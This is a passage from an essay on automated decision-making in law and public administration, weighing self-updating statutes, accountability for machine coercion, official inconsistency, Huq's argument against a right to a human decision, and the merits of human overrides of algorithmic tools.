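Blass argues more broadly that two systems are equivalent only from the viewpoint of a particular observer. A program that reached the same verdicts as a judge would look identical to someone who saw only the verdicts, but it might change how other people behave. In 1984 the US Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act to make judges' sentences more uniform. Blass writes that the prospect of a guaranteed sentence unexpectedly led most defendants to accept plea deals instead of going to trial. Guilty pleas were already common before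 1984, so the Act can explain only part of this. But limiting judges' discretion did make prosecutors' choice of charges more important.

### Past majorities and present voters

Exact execution also preserves the choices of the legislators who passed the law. Later legislators who dislike an ordinary statute can cut the agency's budget or pressure its leaders. This is harder to do with a statute that updates itself, and Cuéllar and Huq see a possible gain for democracy. Voters are most likely to pay attention when a bill is being passed, so they could more easily judge their representatives by that vote. Members who voted to set the harm from pollution at $40 per tonne would have to answer for the limits the algorithm derived from that figure.

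The disadvantage is that a majority that has lost power could keep setting policy through its algorithm. An ordinary statute goes out of date, which gives a new legislature a reason to reopen it, whereas a self-updating one keeps working. The $40 figure could still determine pollution limits 20 years later, even if most voters then think a tonne does $60 of harm. The new majority could amend the figure, but in the United States a minority in one chamber can sometimes block a bill. Legislators could reduce the problem by making the figure expire every few years, but factories would then find it harder to plan.

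Discretion gives later generations another way to adapt a law. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, accepts that leaving a law's aims partly unspecified can be valuable, because officials can then update the law and lawmakers lack the power to define it completely. He adds that a political system can provide other ways to reconsider a law, so adapting it does not require a human to decide each case.

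### Someone to answer for coercion

Other critics object to coercion by a machine even when the result is right. Cuéllar and Huq suggest that some coercion may be illegitimate without human oversight. They also want people to accept responsibility for the effects of coercion, including lost income and damaged reputations.

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that authorisation is a relationship between people, so a chain of authority that ends in a program does not reach a person. People wrote the program's rules, but the paper argues that this is not enough when a decision needs judgement that nobody could specify in advance, because the designers' authority does not extend to circumstances they did not anticipate. This argument fits a decision about a family's needs, but it fits a fixed fine for an expired parking permit less well, because the designers could specify everything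 and a minister can answer for the rule.

Susienka goes further in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026). She argues that someone must bear the moral weight of a grave decision, such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, even if the machine is right and human experts agree with it. In her view, the person affected deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake in that person's life, and people who hand such decisions to machines lose some of their own capacity for responsibility. She limits the claim to high-stakes cases and wants public debate to settle which these are. Someone denied unemployment benefit for four weeks could lose her home, even though the sum is small to the government.

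A related view is that decision-makers owe people a certain kind of consideration, a duty that concerns both what they know and how they act. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that automated systems sometimes violate this duty, and they regard such violations as a strong reason against opaque systems.

Other philosophers doubt that a good reason has to come from a person. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that an algorithm should be able to help people understand why its decision is correct. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) question in *No right to an explanation* whether people have a general right to an explanation. If Muralidharan and Savulescu are right, a tenant who receives a sound legal justification has what she needs, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

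The law professor Frank Pasquale disagrees. *Combatting the Code book forum* (2025), published on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, takes up his phrase "reasons without human reason-givers" and describes the result as a mere imitation of accountability. The difference matters most when the reasons are bad. A tribunal can question an official who gave them, and her superiors can discipline her. Programmers can correct a program, but this does not make anyone answer for the harm. However, an official can meaningfully answer for reasons only if she considered them before signing.

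### How consistent are officials?

Supporters of automation reply that the alternative is real officials, who may be inconsistent, prejudiced or unwilling to do what the legislature asked. The American disability judges and the Dutch student-grant officials are two examples.

Federal judges in the United States had to follow sentencing guidelines, which Huq describes as a very elementary algorithm, until the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. He cites research which found that differences in sentencing between judges then doubled, so that a defendant assigned a harsh judge could receive a sentence six months longer. Some studies also found larger racial disparities. These figures are more than a decade old, and Huq accepts that disparities alone do not prove a system is flawed, because that depends on why the state punishes people. The earlier system was also less uniform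 than it appeared if prosecutors were making many of the important choices.

More recent research has often studied prediction. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews studies, most of them American, of tools that estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or reoffend. Comparisons between algorithms and people gave mixed results. In one earlier review of six tools used before trial, scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In 100 pairs of defendants, each with one who later missed court and one who did not, a tool that scores 0.7 will give the first a higher risk in about 70.

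These scores show that the tools are useful but often wrong, though they don't measure how faithfully judges or machines apply a statute. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object to the common inference that because people decide badly, machines would improve matters. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that such comparisons between humans and machines leave out.

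Purely human processes to compare with a machine are also becoming harder to find. Nevada planned to have an AI tool draft rulings on disputed unemployment claims from hearing transcripts and evidence, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). A human referee would sign the ruling if she agreed with it. The state expected this to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Official statistics might count the result as a human decision, but a referee could hardly reread the evidence in five minutes. If she disagreed, she would revise the ruling, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. An investigation might improve the tool, but the prospect of one might discourage her from disagreeing.

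The sentencing figures have a similar problem, because federal judges still had to calculate the guideline range after 2005. Conversely, a system trained on officials' past decisions can reproduce their habits. A study that finds the machine and the officials equally consistent may therefore be comparing two mixtures of rules and officials' habits.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

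European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to avoid decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. Huq asks what could justify this right. People design every automated system, so he thinks the right makes sense only as a right to human judgement after the machine has classified someone.

The most persuasive case for it is a story he takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it.

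Huq answers that we have to judge a procedure by its effect on everyone. People with bad claims will appeal too, and reviewers will believe some of them. Suppose a program refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and 60 people with good claims and 180 with bad ones ask for a human review.

| Review | Wrongful refusals remaining | Wrongful payments added | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
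| Reviewer right 80% of the time | 52 | 36 | 88 |
| Reviewer right 70% of the time | 58 | 54 | 112 |

In this example, review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer is right more than 75 percent of the time. But the total gives every error the same weight. If refusing someone who is entitled is five times as bad as paying someone who is not, the errors without review have a weight of 500. With the less accurate reviewer, the weight falls to 5 × 58 + 54 = 344, so review is worthwhile even though it produces more errors. Huq rightly insists that wrongful payments also do harm, since the money could have gone to someone in need. It is for the legislature to decide how serious that harm is compared with a wrongful refusal.

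Huq's second argument contradicts Aristotle's. If a law makes only certain facts relevant, Huq sees no point in letting people present others. A driver who did 60 in a 50 zone gains nothing by explaining that the road was empty. Aristotle would reply that equity exists for facts the general rule left out. Huq's argument is convincing where the legislature meant to exclude such facts, but much less so where it never thought of them.

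Huq also argues that mercy cannot support a right, because nobody is entitled to it. This does not rule out equity as a basis for one. Someone who asks for mercy accepts that the law is against her, whereas the tenant with the carer claims that the legislators would have included her.

Huq thinks a human hearing can disrespect people's dignity, though many people feel that it respects theirs. This is particularly so in welfare offices and criminal courts, where an overworked stranger may judge someone's life in minutes. A machine, unlike a person, has no dislikes that could affect the decision. Instead of a human hearing, Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a system that has sound training data, meets industry standards and protects due process, privacy and equality.

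Coglianese supports him in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), and predicts that people may one day demand machine decisions, especially if the alternative is waiting years for an official. He notes that eBay customers who use its automated dispute system are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. This shows that people can accept automated justice, but benefits claimants, unlike eBay customers, cannot go elsewhere if they are dissatisfied.

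In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that individuals should have a right to contest AI decisions, in addition to oversight of the whole system. This reply does not require human beings to be more accurate. Huq prefers audits and better training data to individual appeals, and warns that appeals can delay fixing the whole system. But auditors find only the errors they look for, and an appeal like Taylor's can reveal one that nobody had thought of. An agency that used successful appeals to correct the program could also help later claimants.

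Huq thinks officials should decide, rather than machines, when there is too little data, when nobody can measure the relevant outcome, or when the question has an ethical element. He wrote in 2020, before language models could draft a plausible ruling on almost any question. That ability does not remove the ethical element, so his limit would still rule out machine decisions on many questions about what is "appropriate" or "reasonable".

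### Override as a compromise

An override would let the machine handle ordinary cases and an official correct the rest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's framework helps explain when this works. They describe the two predictions as follows:

machine: f(X)

human: g(X, U, ε)

X stands for the recorded facts, which both the machine and the official can use. U stands for relevant facts that only the official can see. The last term, ε, is noise, such as the official's tiredness or a person's manner. The functions f and g describe how the machine and the official turn this information into a prediction.

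An override based on U can restore the purpose of a statute, as when an official learns that the carer pays no rent, which the address register does not record. The same power lets an official act on ε, for example by refusing a claimant who was rude, and this makes decisions arbitrary again. Agencies can require a written reason, which makes arbitrary overrides harder to defend, although the official may write down a better reason than the real one.

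The evidence on whether human overrides improve predictions is discouraging. Huq cites a study in which probation officers' overrides made a risk assessment less accurate, and another, of federal officers, with a similar result. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that American judges often override risk tools, and that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They found little evidence on when overrides make decisions better or worse.

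Part of the difficulty is that researchers cannot see what would have happened otherwise. If a judge detains a man whom the tool would have released, nobody learns whether he would have returned to court. A judge may also depart from the tool for a lawful reason unrelated to risk, such as the seriousness of the crime, and a study of reoffending would count this as a mistake. In a benefits case, the right answer is a legal conclusion, so studies of prediction are only weak evidence about whether overrides would make decisions more faithful. The Australian review of cancelled unemployment payments is more relevant, since reviewers thought lawful use of discretion would have prevented the cancellation in about two thirds of cases.

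Officials who have the power to override a recommendation vary in how often they use it. Judges are independent and used to disagreeing with advice, while Polish caseworkers seldom rejected a recommended profile. In *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, Davy reports that Australia's aged care tool allows overrides only in a few set circumstances, and argues that treating everyone the same way is not necessarily fair to people whose needs do not fit standard categories.

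Overrides can also favour people who know how to ask for them. Levesque (2024) calls it "analog privilege" when elites receive human attention while an automated rule handles everyone else. Huq likewise expects wealth and education to affect who appeals. An agency could reduce this bias by reviewing a random sample of refusals, whether or not the claimants complain.

*AllotNet* (2026) proposes another design, a system for humanitarian aid that ranks households and puts them in a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own", because some mistakes lead only to a wasted trip while others leave a family without aid. This suits a statute under which wrongful refusals are much worse than wrongful payments. The paper acknowledges that human oversight is no guarantee. If the aid runs out before the reviewers reach the end of the queue, a low rank has the same effect as a refusal,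 even though no official has decided to refuse anyone.
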